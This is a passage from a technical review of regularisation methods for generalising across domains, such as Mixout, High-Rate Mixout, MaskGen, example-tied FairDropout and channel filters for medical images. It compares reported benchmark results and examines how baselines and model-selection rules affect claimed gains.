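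A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained network computes the feature x₁ + x₂, which the last layer multiplies by a weight v. In the source data, x₂ is always 0. Linear probing trains only v and finds v = 2, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning also adjusts the weights inside the feature. If v starts at 1, then v and the weight on x₁ both grow to √2, and their product is 2, which fits the source data. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in every training example. The network now multiplies x₂ by about 1.41 instead of 2, so its output is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0.

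Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Their remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything, so that the inner layers change less. This improved accuracy on shifted data by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still did better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poor or the two domains were very similar.

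### How Mixout works

Mixout limits the damage by repeatedly returning random weights to their pretrained values. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, introduced it for language models. In each training step, every weight has a probability p, the swap rate, of taking its pretrained value u. Otherwise it takes the value u + (w − u)/(1 − p), where w is the current fine-tuned weight. The factor 1/(1 − p) keeps the average at w, as in dropout. (Lee and colleagues group the weights leaving each unit and swap them together.)

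For example, suppose fine-tuning has moved a weight from 2.0 to 2.1, and the swap rate is 0.8. In four steps out of five, the network uses 2.0, and in the fifth it uses 2.0 + 0.1/0.2 = 2.5. Dropout at the same rate would use 0 four times and 10.5 once. Both average 2.1, but the noise from dropout is 21 times larger because it scales with the whole weight rather than the change.

In a linear model with squared loss and a separate mask for each feature, Mixout adds the penalty λ Σ xⱼ²(wⱼ − uⱼ)², where uⱼ is the pretrained value of weight wⱼ. This is the dropout penalty derived earlier, with wⱼ − uⱼ in place of wⱼ and the swap rate in place of the dropout rate in λ. Mixout therefore pulls weights towards their pretrained values, whereas dropout pulls them towards zero. Lee and colleagues proved a related lower bound for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. Neural networks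 don't have such losses, so the result is only a guide.

Lee and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits supported this. They pretrained a small network on one collection of digits and fine-tuned it on another. Higher rates kept the weights closer to their starting values with Mixout but moved them further away with dropout. Accuracy on the first collection fell from 99% to about 72% with Mixout, and fell further with dropout.

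They then fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters, on four tasks with small training sets, using 20 runs per task. The mean score over the four tasks was 65.3 with the usual dropout rate of 0.1 and 75.1 with Mixout at 0.8. The average of the best scores on each task rose only from 79.4 to 79.7, so Mixout mainly prevented failed runs. On one task, seven of the 20 ordinary runs did no better than chance, compared with one run using Mixout at 0.7. Mixout made almost no difference on a larger dataset where fine-tuning was already stable. None of these tests involved an unseen domain.

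### High-Rate Mixout on unseen domains

*High-Rate Mixout*, released in October 2025 and presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, applies the method to domain generalisation. The best swap rates were 0.9 for a vision transformer and 0.8 for a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's accuracy dropped sharply at 0.9, perhaps because a convolutional layer has fewer filters, so too few of them get trained in each step.

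The Montreal group swaps whole convolutional kernels in the ResNet-50, for the same reason that channel dropout removes whole channels. On Office-Home, swapping whole kernels was 1.6 points more accurate than swapping single weights. In the transformer, grouping the weights made little difference.

The table compares High-Rate Mixout with ERM and with two combinations of 18 fine-tuned models, all using a ResNet-50.

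| Unseen domains of | ERM (%) | Ensemble of 18 (%) | Weight average of 18 (%) | High-Rate Mixout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.66 | 89.05 | 89.21 | 87.94 |
| VLCS | 79.64 | 80.03 | 79.83 | 79.40 |
| Office-Home | 70.46 | 71.77 | 71.74 | 72.14 |
| Terra Incognita | 52.62 | 54.10 | 55.68 | 58.42 |
| DomainNet | 48.48 | 49.11 | 48.40 | 47.69 |
| Average | 67.77 | 68.80 | 68.96 | 69.12 |

High-Rate Mixout has the highest average, but 86% of its gain over ERM comes from Terra Incognita. On VLCS and DomainNet it is less accurate than ERM. Without Terra Incognita, its average would be 71.8%, above ERM (71.6%) but below the ensemble (72.5%) and the weight average (72.3%).

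With ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, ERM averaged 65.36%, High-Rate Mixout 66.32% and the two combinations about 67%. Some High-Rate Mixout figures differ within the paper. The separate domain scores give 88.25% on PACS with the ResNet-50, and 47.16% instead of 45.51% on Terra Incognita with the transformer. Using the higher Terra Incognita score would raise High-Rate Mixout's average with the transformer to 66.65%, still below both combinations.

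The gain on Terra Incognita appears at all four camera locations and ranges from 2.4 to 8.0 points. The Montreal group attributes it to richer features, which they say are especially useful on a dataset where features differ so much between domains. The same argument applies to ensembles, but the ensemble gained only 1.5 points there. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that staying near the pretrained weights keeps the network from learning the fixed backgrounds at the training locations.

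### What dropout and Mixout preserve

Very large dropout preserves the network's ability to predict when most of its features are missing, but it does nothing to preserve the pretrained weights. Mixout preserves those weights but never removes a feature, because a swapped kernel still responds as it did after pretraining. Unlike dropout, Mixout therefore doesn't force the network to find substitutes for missing features. If the pretrained network already responds strongly to grass, Mixout preserves that response along with the useful ones.

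The PACS results fit this difference. Channel dropout, RSC, InfoDrop and DomainDrop all gained most on sketches, which lack colour and most texture. High-Rate Mixout scored 79.3% on sketches with a ResNet-50, compared with 79.5% for ERM. Its largest PACS gain was 1.8 points, on cartoons.

The effect of dropout also depends on which layers it is applied to. When the Montreal group applied it throughout a pretrained ResNet-50, a rate of only 0.1 lowered accuracy on unseen Office-Home domains by 5.4 points, and higher rates quickly destroyed the model. Zhang and Bottou could use a rate of 0.9 because they did not apply dropout to the inner layers.

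Closeness to the pretrained weights does not fully explain Mixout's gains. On Office-Home with a ResNet-50, penalising distance from those weights raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.6%, and training the last layer before the others raised it to 70.7%. High-Rate Mixout reached 72.1%. Drawing new random masks during training was important in these tests. Keeping the same mask throughout gave 67.3%, even with the swap rate lowered to 0.1 to stop training from diverging.

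The group's preferred explanation is that Mixout, like dropout, approximates an ensemble of subnetworks. Pairs of subnetworks in the transformer did disagree, on 28% of source images and 43% of images from an unseen Office-Home domain. But averaging the predictions of 100 subnetworks on the unseen domain was about one point less accurate than using the single network with its average weights. If the benefit came only from approximating the ensemble, the single network should not be more accurate than the ensemble itself.

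WiSE-FT, a related method, averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights once, after training. Lin, Tan and colleagues found that it correctly classifies many images that both original models get wrong. Suppose one model scores an image of a cow as 0.4 for cow, 0.5 for camel and 0.1 for horse, and the other scores it as 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Both are wrong, but because they make different mistakes, their average scores favour cow, with 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the others.

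### Training cost compared with ensembles

High-Rate Mixout trains one model, while the ensembles in its comparison need 18. The ensemble also has to run all 18 models on every test image, whereas a weight average, like Mixout, runs as a single network.

Each Mixout step should also require less computation than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. A training step has three parts that take roughly equal computation: making the predictions, computing gradients for the activations and computing gradients for the weights. At swap rate p, Mixout can skip a share p of the last part, which reduces the total computation to (3 − p)/3 of the original, or 73% at a rate of 0.8 and 70% at 0.9. The memory for weight gradients falls by up to 90%.

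These savings are estimates, and implementations do not achieve them automatically. In *Revisiting Mixout*, a second paper from the Montreal group, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) measured the original Mixout on a larger transformer. One step took 142.5 milliseconds and used 3.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 70.4 milliseconds and 3.2 gigabytes for ordinary fine-tuning. A version with specialised code used 2.6 gigabytes but still took 123.1 milliseconds.

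The comparison with 18 models is also somewhat skewed in Mixout's favour. Those models came from the search over training settings, which researchers often run anyway, and Mixout had its own search, including nine possible swap rates. Mixout needs less storage and less computation at test time than an ensemble, but the total computation needed to develop a model may differ by much less than the ratio of 18 to 0.73 suggests.

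### Tests on larger models

Few researchers have tested either idea on larger models under a change of domain. No one seems to have published a test of 90% dropout on the last representation of a large language model or a large model trained on both images and text.

The closest test of Mixout is in *Revisiting Mixout*, which uses CLIP. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and it can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the class names. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned its ViT-B/16 version with several methods, using a swap rate of 0.9 for Mixout. For DomainNet, they trained on one domain and tested on three others. The ImageNet column averages four altered or newly collected versions of the dataset. The camera-trap scores are for unseen locations and use macro-F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight.

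| Method | DomainNet (%) | ImageNet variants (%) | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.1 | 59.1 | 12.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.5 | 56.5 | 36.4 |
| Weight average of five models | 65.0 | 60.0 | 37.6 |
| Fixed random mask | 69.4 | 60.5 | 35.2 |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 54.4 | 32.9 |
| GMixout | 72.3 | 60.7 | 37.0 |

Plain Mixout performed worse than CLIP without fine-tuning on DomainNet and the ImageNet variants, and worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the variants and the camera traps. The camera-trap result contrasts with the large gain on Terra Incognita, though the pretrained model, dataset and measure all differ. A fixed random mask beat Mixout in all three columns, whereas in *High-Rate Mixout* a fixed mask did much worse. Mixout's advantages in smaller networks therefore do not carry over reliably to CLIP.

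GMixout, the group's modified version, keeps each mask for many steps, so a training run uses only about 30. When it changes the mask, it also moves the reference weights part of the way towards the fine-tuned ones. The group argues that changing the mask at every step makes the subnetworks too similar, and that fixed reference weights limit how far the model can adapt. GMixout improved on the untouched model in every column. The gain over a fixed random mask was 2.9 points on DomainNet but only 0.2 on the ImageNet variants.

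Aminbeidokhti and colleagues also fine-tuned the 428-million-parameter version of CLIP on two DomainNet domains. After training on real images, GMixout scored 76.2% on the other domains, compared with 74.2% without fine-tuning. After training on sketches, it scored 81.4%, compared with 79.2%. They did not test plain Mixout at this size.

For dropout, the nearest evidence comes from *Dropout Prompt Learning* (2025), which adapts models of images and text by learning prompts, short inputs that steer a model while its weights stay fixed. Accuracy on new classes was 75.5% without dropout, 74.5% at a dropout rate of 0.3 and 73.5% at 0.5. A version that adapts the removal to individual tokens (pieces of image or text) raised accuracy to 77.4%. These results do not contradict Zhang and Bottou, because they concern new classes rather than new domains and the dropout does not act on the last representation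 alone. They do show that high rates of random dropout can harm such models.

Work on language models typically uses much lower rates. Many researchers fine-tune these models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) cites recommended LoRA dropout rates of 0.1 for models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.05 for those with 33 or 65 billion. In *FedLoDrop* (2025), which tests LoRA with dropout on RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, accuracy rose and then fell as the rate increased. These rates apply to the added matrices, where dropout can remove much of what the model is able to learn.

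*HFT* (2024) is closer to Mixout. It fine-tunes a language model in rounds, freezing a random half of the parameters in each round so that the model keeps more of its earlier abilities. Its masks last for a whole round, as in GMixout, but its rate of 50% is well below the 80% or 90% that worked best for unseen image domains.

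## Shifts between hospitals and minority groups

On PACS, most of the gain from removing features came from sketches, which lack colour and most texture. Medical scans of the same organ differ because hospitals use different scanners and settings, and because some patients are sicker than others. A model can also fail within a single dataset, on a group that is rare in training. Researchers have adapted dropout to both problems.

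### How MaskGen hides the scan

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) introduces MaskGen, a method for segmentation, in which a network marks the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that belong to an organ or a tumour. MaskGen gives the network the scan, which is a single channel of brightness values, along with feature maps from anatomix. Anatomix is a network already trained on synthetic scans to respond similarly to the same anatomy whatever kind of scanner produced the image, and its weights stay frozen throughout.

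Within the source domain, the scan contains useful detail that the anatomix features lack. A network that receives both tends to rely on the scan and neglect the features, so it fails on domains where brightness has a different meaning. MaskGen therefore sets each input channel to zero with probability r, the mask rate, during training. The scan is a single channel, so at a rate of 0.5 it is missing half the time, and the network has to find the organ from whichever anatomix features remain. If there are ten features, all of them are missing in only about one in 1,000 draws.

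Masking the input also avoids a problem with masking hidden layers, where copies of a masked feature can remain in other units. At the input, brightness is confined to one channel, except for any brightness information that remains in anatomix's output.

Diaz and colleagues support the design with two proofs. The first uses a simpler scheme in which a mask hides either the scan, all the features, or nothing. Whenever the scan was hidden, a network that ignored the features would give every patient the same prediction. Using the features would lower that part of the loss, so training cannot settle on such a network. The proof assumes that learning from the features doesn't raise the loss when both sources are present, and measurements during training on brain tumours mostly agreed with this. The proof guarantees that the network uses the features to some extent, but not that it uses them enough.

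The second proof shows that, in every domain, the best possible predictor using both the scan and the features is better than the best possible predictor using the features alone. Diaz and colleagues conclude that the features guarantee a minimum level of performance and the scan raises it. But the best predictor can differ between domains. Bone is bright in CT and mostly dark in MRI, so brightness helps to locate bone in both, but the rule is reversed. A network trained on CT learns only the CT rule and could do worse on MRI with the scan than without it. The proof applies to a predictor fitted to each domain, but domain generalisation does not allow fitting to the unseen domain.

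### MaskGen and channel dropout on six datasets

The usual measure of segmentation is the Dice score,

100 × 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the set of voxels the network marks and B the correct set. If each contains 1,000 voxels and they share 600, the score is 60. Diaz and colleagues compared MaskGen with ordinary channel dropout in all the convolutional layers of a network that receives only the scan. All three methods below used the same strong data augmentation.

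| Dataset | Training scans → test scans | ERM | Channel dropout | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS | abdominal organs, CT → MRI | 57.4 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| BraTS | brain tumours, three kinds of MRI → a fourth | 38.9 | 39.8 | 46.2 |
| CoW | brain arteries, CT → MRI | 24.6 | 33.0 | 47.8 |
| HVSMR | hearts, mild or moderate disease → severe | 63.6 | 65.3 | 65.8 |
| PanDG | pancreas, one MRI phase → another, different hospitals | 25.3 | 35.3 | 46.0 |
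| Prostate | prostate MRI, some hospitals → others | 83.0 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Average | | 48.8 | 54.0 | 59.7 |

Random channel dropout beats ERM on all six datasets, by 8 to 10 points on AMOS, CoW and PanDG and by less than 2 on the others. Its average is also higher than RSC's 51.1 in this comparison, although RSC masked features only in the deepest part of the encoder. MaskGen beats channel dropout by half a point on AMOS and HVSMR, which is less than the standard errors.

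Prostate is the only dataset in which the hospital alone changes, and neither method gains much on it. ERM already scores 83.0 there, so changing hospitals lowered performance far less than switching from CT to MRI.

GIN+IPA, which trains a model to make consistent predictions on scans distorted by random filters, beat MaskGen on PanDG with a score of 50.3, and RSC beat it on HVSMR with 66.2. GIN+IPA averaged 58.0 over the six datasets, but it lengthened training on BraTS by 450%, compared with 26% for MaskGen.

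### Separating the masks from the extra input

MaskGen and channel dropout differ both in where they mask and in their inputs, because only MaskGen receives the anatomix features. Diaz and colleagues present their comparison of the two as a test of where to mask, but it can't separate these effects. Their tests of the mask rate are more informative because the network has both sources at every rate. The table gives Dice scores on validation scans and includes a network that sees only the anatomix features for comparison.

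| Dataset | Features only | Both, r = 0 | Both, r = 0.25 | Both, r = 0.5 | Both, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOS | 64.4 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| BraTS | 41.3 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| CoW | 51.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| HVSMR | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 62.0 |
| PanDG | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| Average | 59.7 | 59.0 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 62.6 |

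Adding the scan to the features lowers the average slightly without masks, but raises it by 3.0 points with a mask rate of 0.5. Masking therefore helps the network combine the two sources, with a gain of 3.7 points over no masking.

Masking explains more of MaskGen's lead on some datasets than on others. On CoW, masking adds at most 3.2 points on the validation scans, while MaskGen leads channel dropout by 14.8 points on the test scans, so most of that lead must come from the anatomix features. On BraTS and PanDG, masking adds 5.5 and 8.8 points, close to MaskGen's leads of 6.4 and 10.7. These comparisons are rough because the gains from masking and the leads were measured on different scans.

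The features also have to stay frozen. When Diaz and colleagues fine-tuned anatomix for each task, it averaged 47.4 on the test scans, slightly less than ERM. This resembles the damage that fine-tuning did to pretrained features in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. The masks don't depend on anatomix, though. With features from nnInteractive, another medical network, a suitable mask rate raised the validation score on PanDG from 49.0 to 59.0.

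Masking matters most when labelled scans are scarce. With five training patients, the validation score on AMOS rose from 23.5 without masks to 53.6 at a masking rate of 0.75, and on Prostate from 68.4 to 82.5 at a rate of 0.5. On CoW, the score rose from 39.0 to 43.5, fell to 37.7 and rose again to 43.0 as the rate increased.

Diaz and colleagues chose the mask rate for each dataset by validation score. The validation scores are about as low as the test scores, so the validation scans probably came from the target domain, and the choice may have used information that is not allowed in domain generalisation. The choice had little effect, since a fixed rate of 0.5 on every dataset lowered the test average only from 59.7 to 59.2.

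### Dropping scanner-specific channels in mammograms

Chen, Sun and colleagues presented *Domain Generalization for Mammogram Classification by Suppressing Domain-Specific Features* (2025) at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI. They had no second source of input, so they looked for the scanner's influence inside the network. Their adaptive channel filter closely follows DomainDrop and treats each mammogram dataset as a domain.

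In the channel score, Chen and colleagues use the highest activation anywhere in the image instead of the average. They exaggerate the differences between scores, compute a threshold with another linear layer, and drop every channel above it. The scores alone therefore determine which channels are dropped, whereas DomainDrop chooses partly at random. They apply the filter only during training, in one random layer per image. It is unclear how the layer that sets the threshold is trained, because a hard cut-off passes no useful gradient back to it.

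The full method also perturbs the low frequencies of the feature maps, which carry smooth shading and much of a scanner's style. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on two of three datasets and tested it on the third. The datasets were INbreast, which is public and has 410 images, and two private sets, InH1 with 513 images and InH2 with 956.

| Method | InH1 (%) | InH2 (%) | INbreast (%) | Average (%) |
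|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.90 | 74.48 | 75.61 | 74.33 |
| Channel filter alone | 74.85 | 78.13 | 78.54 | 77.17 |
| Low-frequency perturbation alone | 73.89 | 77.24 | 78.59 | 76.57 |
| Both | 75.82 | 78.87 | 79.76 | 78.15 |

The filter alone gains 2.8 points. On INbreast, its gain corresponds to about 12 images. The comparison includes neither random channel dropout nor DomainDrop, so it doesn't show whether choosing the channels helped. A reviewer of Chen and colleagues pointed out that DomainDrop was missing and called the method a straightforward combination of DomainDrop and ALOFT, an earlier technique that alters low frequencies. Chen and colleagues also chose the share of the spectrum to perturb by average accuracy on the three datasets, which slightly favours the combined result.

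Accuracy is a weak measure here because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, and cancers are usually the rarer class. As with DomainDrop, the filter may remove channels that detect tumours if one hospital has more cancer cases than another.

### Removing channels one at a time

A domain classifier needs at least two source domains, but *AngioDG* (Atwany, Lashgari and colleagues, 2025) uses only one, a set of X-ray images of the heart's arteries from a hospital in Shanghai, with 173 images for training and 86 for validation. It removes channels to measure what each one does, but training involves no channel dropout.

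AngioDG first trains a segmentation network in the usual way, with an extra loss that discourages the channels of the first layer from responding alike. It then sets one first-layer channel to zero, measures the Dice score on the validation images, restores the channel and moves on to the next. If d is the relative change in the score, the channel gets the weight

1 + ln(1 + |d|) if the score fell, and 1 − ln(1 + |d|) if it rose.

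Suppose the intact network scores 80. If removing a channel lowers the score to 76, d is −0.05 and the channel's weight is 1.049. If removing another channel raises the score to 80.8, that channel's weight is 0.990. These small adjustments are the starting values in an attention module, which mixes the channels according to their similarity and weights. The network then trains with the module for 20 more epochs, during which the weights can change further. AngioDG discards the module at test time.

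Atwany and colleagues call a channel domain-invariant if the score falls without it, and domain-specific if the score rises. But the validation images come from the same hospital as the training images, so a channel that detects a quirk of that hospital's equipment would count as invariant if it improved the score. In the collection of cows and camels, a channel that detects grass would easily count as invariant. Atwany and colleagues describe the measure as a heuristic.

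The gains on five unseen datasets were small.

| Unseen dataset | Baseline | With decorrelated channels | AngioDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxAMI | 78.87 | 78.98 | 79.38 |
| UMAE | 69.12 | 68.12 | 68.90 |
| CHUAC | 69.09 | 70.87 | 71.55 |
| XCAD | 75.34 | 75.71 | 75.91 |
| MTU | 82.35 | 82.61 | 82.76 |
| Average | 74.95 | 75.26 | 75.70 |

AngioDG raises the average Dice score by 0.75 points. Measuring and reweighting the channels accounts for at most 0.44 of that, and even this part could come from the additional training, since no published comparison uses the same attention module with equal weights. The baseline was still slightly better on UMAE. AngioDG averaged 0.2 points more than the best augmentation method, EFDMix, which trains on images with mixed styles and averaged 75.48. Its centreline Dice, which measures whether the vessels stay connected, was 0.3 points higher.

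### Memorised examples in minority groups

The medical tests used an entirely new target domain, whereas in tests on minority groups every group appears in training but some are very rare. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the usual task is to tell blond hair from other colours. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. A network can reach high average accuracy by associating blond hair with women, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

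Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, found that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified a far larger share of blond men correctly in the training set than in the test set. They suspected that the network had memorised individual training portraits. To check, they took 100 training images of blond men, the minority group, and 100 from the other groups, and removed the most important channels for each image one by one until the prediction changed. Predictions for blond men changed after fewer removals. In about 75% of cases, removing the channels tied to one blond man's portrait raised worst-group accuracy on the test images.

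Both the test and the remedy come from *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023), which studied wrong labels. Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, so that a network could fit those images only by memorising them. On average, removing 5.1 channels was enough to flip the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were scattered over many layers.

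### How example-tied dropout works

Maini and colleagues then designed example-tied dropout to collect memorised information in known parts of the network. It divides a layer's units, or a convolutional layer's channels, into two sets. Generalising units are active for every example. Each training example has its own fixed selection of memorising units, which are active only when the network trains on that example.

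FairDropout applies this method to minority groups. Suppose a layer has 100 channels and both settings, p_gen and p_mem, are 0.2. The layer then has 20 generalising channels, which all images share, and 80 memorising channels, of which each image is assigned 16. In training, the method zeroes the 64 memorising channels not assigned to the current image. Unlike an ordinary dropout mask, the selection for an image never changes. At test time, the method switches off all 80 memorising channels, and the network predicts from the other 20.

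The fixed selections make memorising easy in the channels meant for it. A generalising channel gets updates from every image, so what it learns about one portrait is soon overwritten or diluted by the others. Only a fifth of the images update any given memorising channel, and each portrait's combination of 16 is practically unique.

In the tests by Maini and colleagues, the separation worked well.

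| Dataset | Memorising units | Correctly labelled training images (%) | Mislabelled training images (%) | Test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | on | 99.9 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | off | 90.8 | 3.1 | 82.7 |
| MNIST | on | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| MNIST | off | 99.2 | 0.1 | 99.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | on | 99.9 | 99.6 | 89.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | off | 95.8 | 1.4 | 89.6 |

For mislabelled images, the percentages measure agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. A network with ordinary dropout still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10.

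Switching off the memorising units also lowered accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images by 9 points. Many of the images the network then misclassified were ambiguous or unusual. Examples from a minority group can be unusual too, and a network may need to memorise some of them to recognise others like them. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge this risk.

### A shared shortcut is not a memorised example

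FairDropout suppresses memorised exceptions, although it is often grouped with methods against spurious features. In the collection where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, the network learns "grass means cow" in its generalising channels, because the rule is useful for nearly every image. It stores the few cows on sand as exceptions in its memorising channels. Switching those channels off removes the exceptions and leaves the rule, so the network still classifies a new cow on sand as a camel.

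The method could even strengthen the shortcut through gradient starvation. Once the memorising channels classify the exceptions correctly, the generalising channels receive a weaker gradient for learning the animal's shape. Nanfack and Belilovsky assume that the generalising channels end up with better features, and leave this assumption to further research.

The CelebA results are nevertheless encouraging. With FairDropout after the third residual block, turning off the memorising channels raised worst-group accuracy on the test images from about 45% to about 80%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the memorising channels were distorting this network's predictions for new faces. The generalising channels must also have learned something about hair that holds for men.

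### Worst-group accuracy on five datasets

Nanfack and Belilovsky compared FairDropout with published results from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 methods. None of the methods had group labels in training or for choosing settings. Besides CelebA, the tests used four datasets:

- Waterbirds pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its smallest group has 56 training images.
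- MetaShift contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words of negation often accompany contradiction.
- MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays, with groups defined by race and gender.

The FairDropout paper swaps the ERM scores for CelebA and Waterbirds, so the table below uses the figures from Yang and colleagues. DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced held-out data, and the last column shows the results of applying it after FairDropout.

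| Dataset | ERM (%) | Best other method (%) | FairDropout (%) | FairDropout with DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.6 | 74.1 (ReSample) | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 89.0 (DFR) | 77.8 | 89.9 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 85.1 (ReWeightCRT) | 85.9 | 87.7 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 66.8 (three methods) | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 68.7 (focal loss) | 70.6 | 70.3 |

FairDropout improves on ERM on every dataset, by 18.0 points on CelebA, 8.7 on Waterbirds and between 2.0 and 3.9 on the others. With the swapped figures, the gains would appear to be 6.5 points on CelebA and 20.2 on Waterbirds.

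A simpler possible explanation for the large gain on CelebA is that the network calls more faces blond. Blond hair is the rarer class, so this would get more blond men right. ReSample, which only balances how often the network sees each class, gains 16.5 points. FairDropout beats ReSample by 1.5 points, which is less than the spread between FairDropout's own runs. Nanfack and Belilovsky report only worst-group accuracy in their benchmark results, so the effect on the other groups is unknown.

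On Waterbirds, FairDropout scores 11.2 points below DFR and level with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Nanfack and Belilovsky note that the pictures are synthetic and that pretrained features already separate the birds well, so retraining the last layer is enough. The result is also consistent with the model using a shared rule about backgrounds, which FairDropout does not target. Combining FairDropout with DFR gives 89.9%, only 0.9 points more than DFR alone.

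The clearest leads over other methods are on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR. Yang and colleagues classify the shift in both as an imbalance between groups rather than a spurious correlation. Reducing memorisation may help more there because the main difficulty is having few examples of a group. However, adding DFR lowers the score slightly on MIMIC-CXR.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. With p_mem at 0.1, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 71.7% when 20% of the units were generalising, but 56.1%, below ERM, when half were. On MIMIC-CXR with the same p_mem, all three shares tested scored below ERM, at 63.2% to 66.2%. Nanfack and Belilovsky chose the two settings and the layer's position by accuracy on the worst class. They did not test ordinary dropout at the same positions, so it is unknown how much of the gain on these datasets requires tying units to examples.

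## How far the reported gains can be compared

A reported gain is a method's score minus a baseline's score. Most papers call the baseline ERM or DeepAll, but its score varies widely between papers, even those by the same group. Guo and colleagues tested PLACE and, two years later, DomainDrop on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home with a ResNet-18. The ERM baselines in the two papers differ by up to 3.3 points.

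### One score and two baselines

| Benchmark | ERM in the PLACE paper (%) | ERM in the DomainDrop paper (%) | PLACE (%) | PLACE's gain over its own baseline (points) | PLACE's gain over the DomainDrop baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.64 | 81.00 | 84.51 | 2.87 | 3.51 |
| VLCS | 72.48 | 75.37 | 77.44 | 4.96 | 2.07 |
| Office-Home | 60.27 | 63.59 | 66.04 | 5.77 | 2.45 |

PLACE seems to help least on PACS when compared with its own baselines, but most on PACS when compared with the DomainDrop baselines. RSC's gain on Office-Home changes sign depending on the baseline. Both papers list its accuracy as 63.26%, which is 3.0 points above one paper's baseline and 0.3 points below the other's.

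The last column is only a rough guide, because the training settings differ too. For PLACE, Guo and colleagues trained for 30 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.004 and kept the network from the last epoch. For DomainDrop, they trained for 50 epochs with an initial rate of 0.002 and kept the network with the best accuracy on held-out source images. PLACE might also have scored higher with DomainDrop's settings.

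On VLCS, the later baseline is 6.4 points higher than the earlier one on VOC2007 and 5.1 points higher on Caltech101, but within 0.2 points on the other two domains. VOC2007 and Caltech101 also account for 72% of PLACE's published gain on VLCS, so much of that gain may come from an unusually weak baseline.

The spread is wider for ResNet-50. All the ERM scores below come from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

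| Source of the ERM score | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, DomainDrop | 81.15 | 66.50 | 40.50 |
| Guo and colleagues, PLACE | 84.68 | – | – |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 85.7 | 67.5 | 41.2 |
| Zhang and Bottou | 87.3 | 71.4 | – |
| *High-Rate Mixout* | 87.66 | 70.46 | 48.48 |

PLACE reached 87.83% on PACS with this network, 3.15 points above its own baseline but only 0.2 points above the ERM score in *High-Rate Mixout*. DomainDrop reached 44.37% on DomainNet, 4.1 points below that paper's ERM score. Training length probably explains part of this gap, since DomainDrop was trained on DomainNet for 5,000 steps and the models in *High-Rate Mixout* for 15,000. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also chose 15,000 steps in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, because the training loss was still falling at 5,000.

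### DomainBed's rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods using the same network, image augmentation and tuning budget. For each method and each unseen domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, trains a network with each and picks one by a stated rule. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their error bars include random variation in the search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

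They compared three rules for selecting a model. Source validation uses held-out images from all the source domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra networks, each without one of the source domains, and tests each network on the domain left out of its training. Oracle selection uses held-out images from the target domain. Domain generalisation does not permit the use of target images, so they treated the oracle scores only as a reference and allowed only one evaluation on the target per combination of settings.

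| Rule for choosing settings | ERM on PACS (%) | ERM on Office-Home (%) | ERM on Terra Incognita (%) | ERM, average of seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 67.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 83.3 | 67.3 | 46.2 | 63.8 |
| Oracle | 87.1 | 67.1 | 52.7 | 68.9 |

On Terra Incognita, oracle selection raises ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points without any change to the training method. A paper that tunes its method on the target domain but its baseline on source data could therefore report a gain of this size for a method that has no effect.

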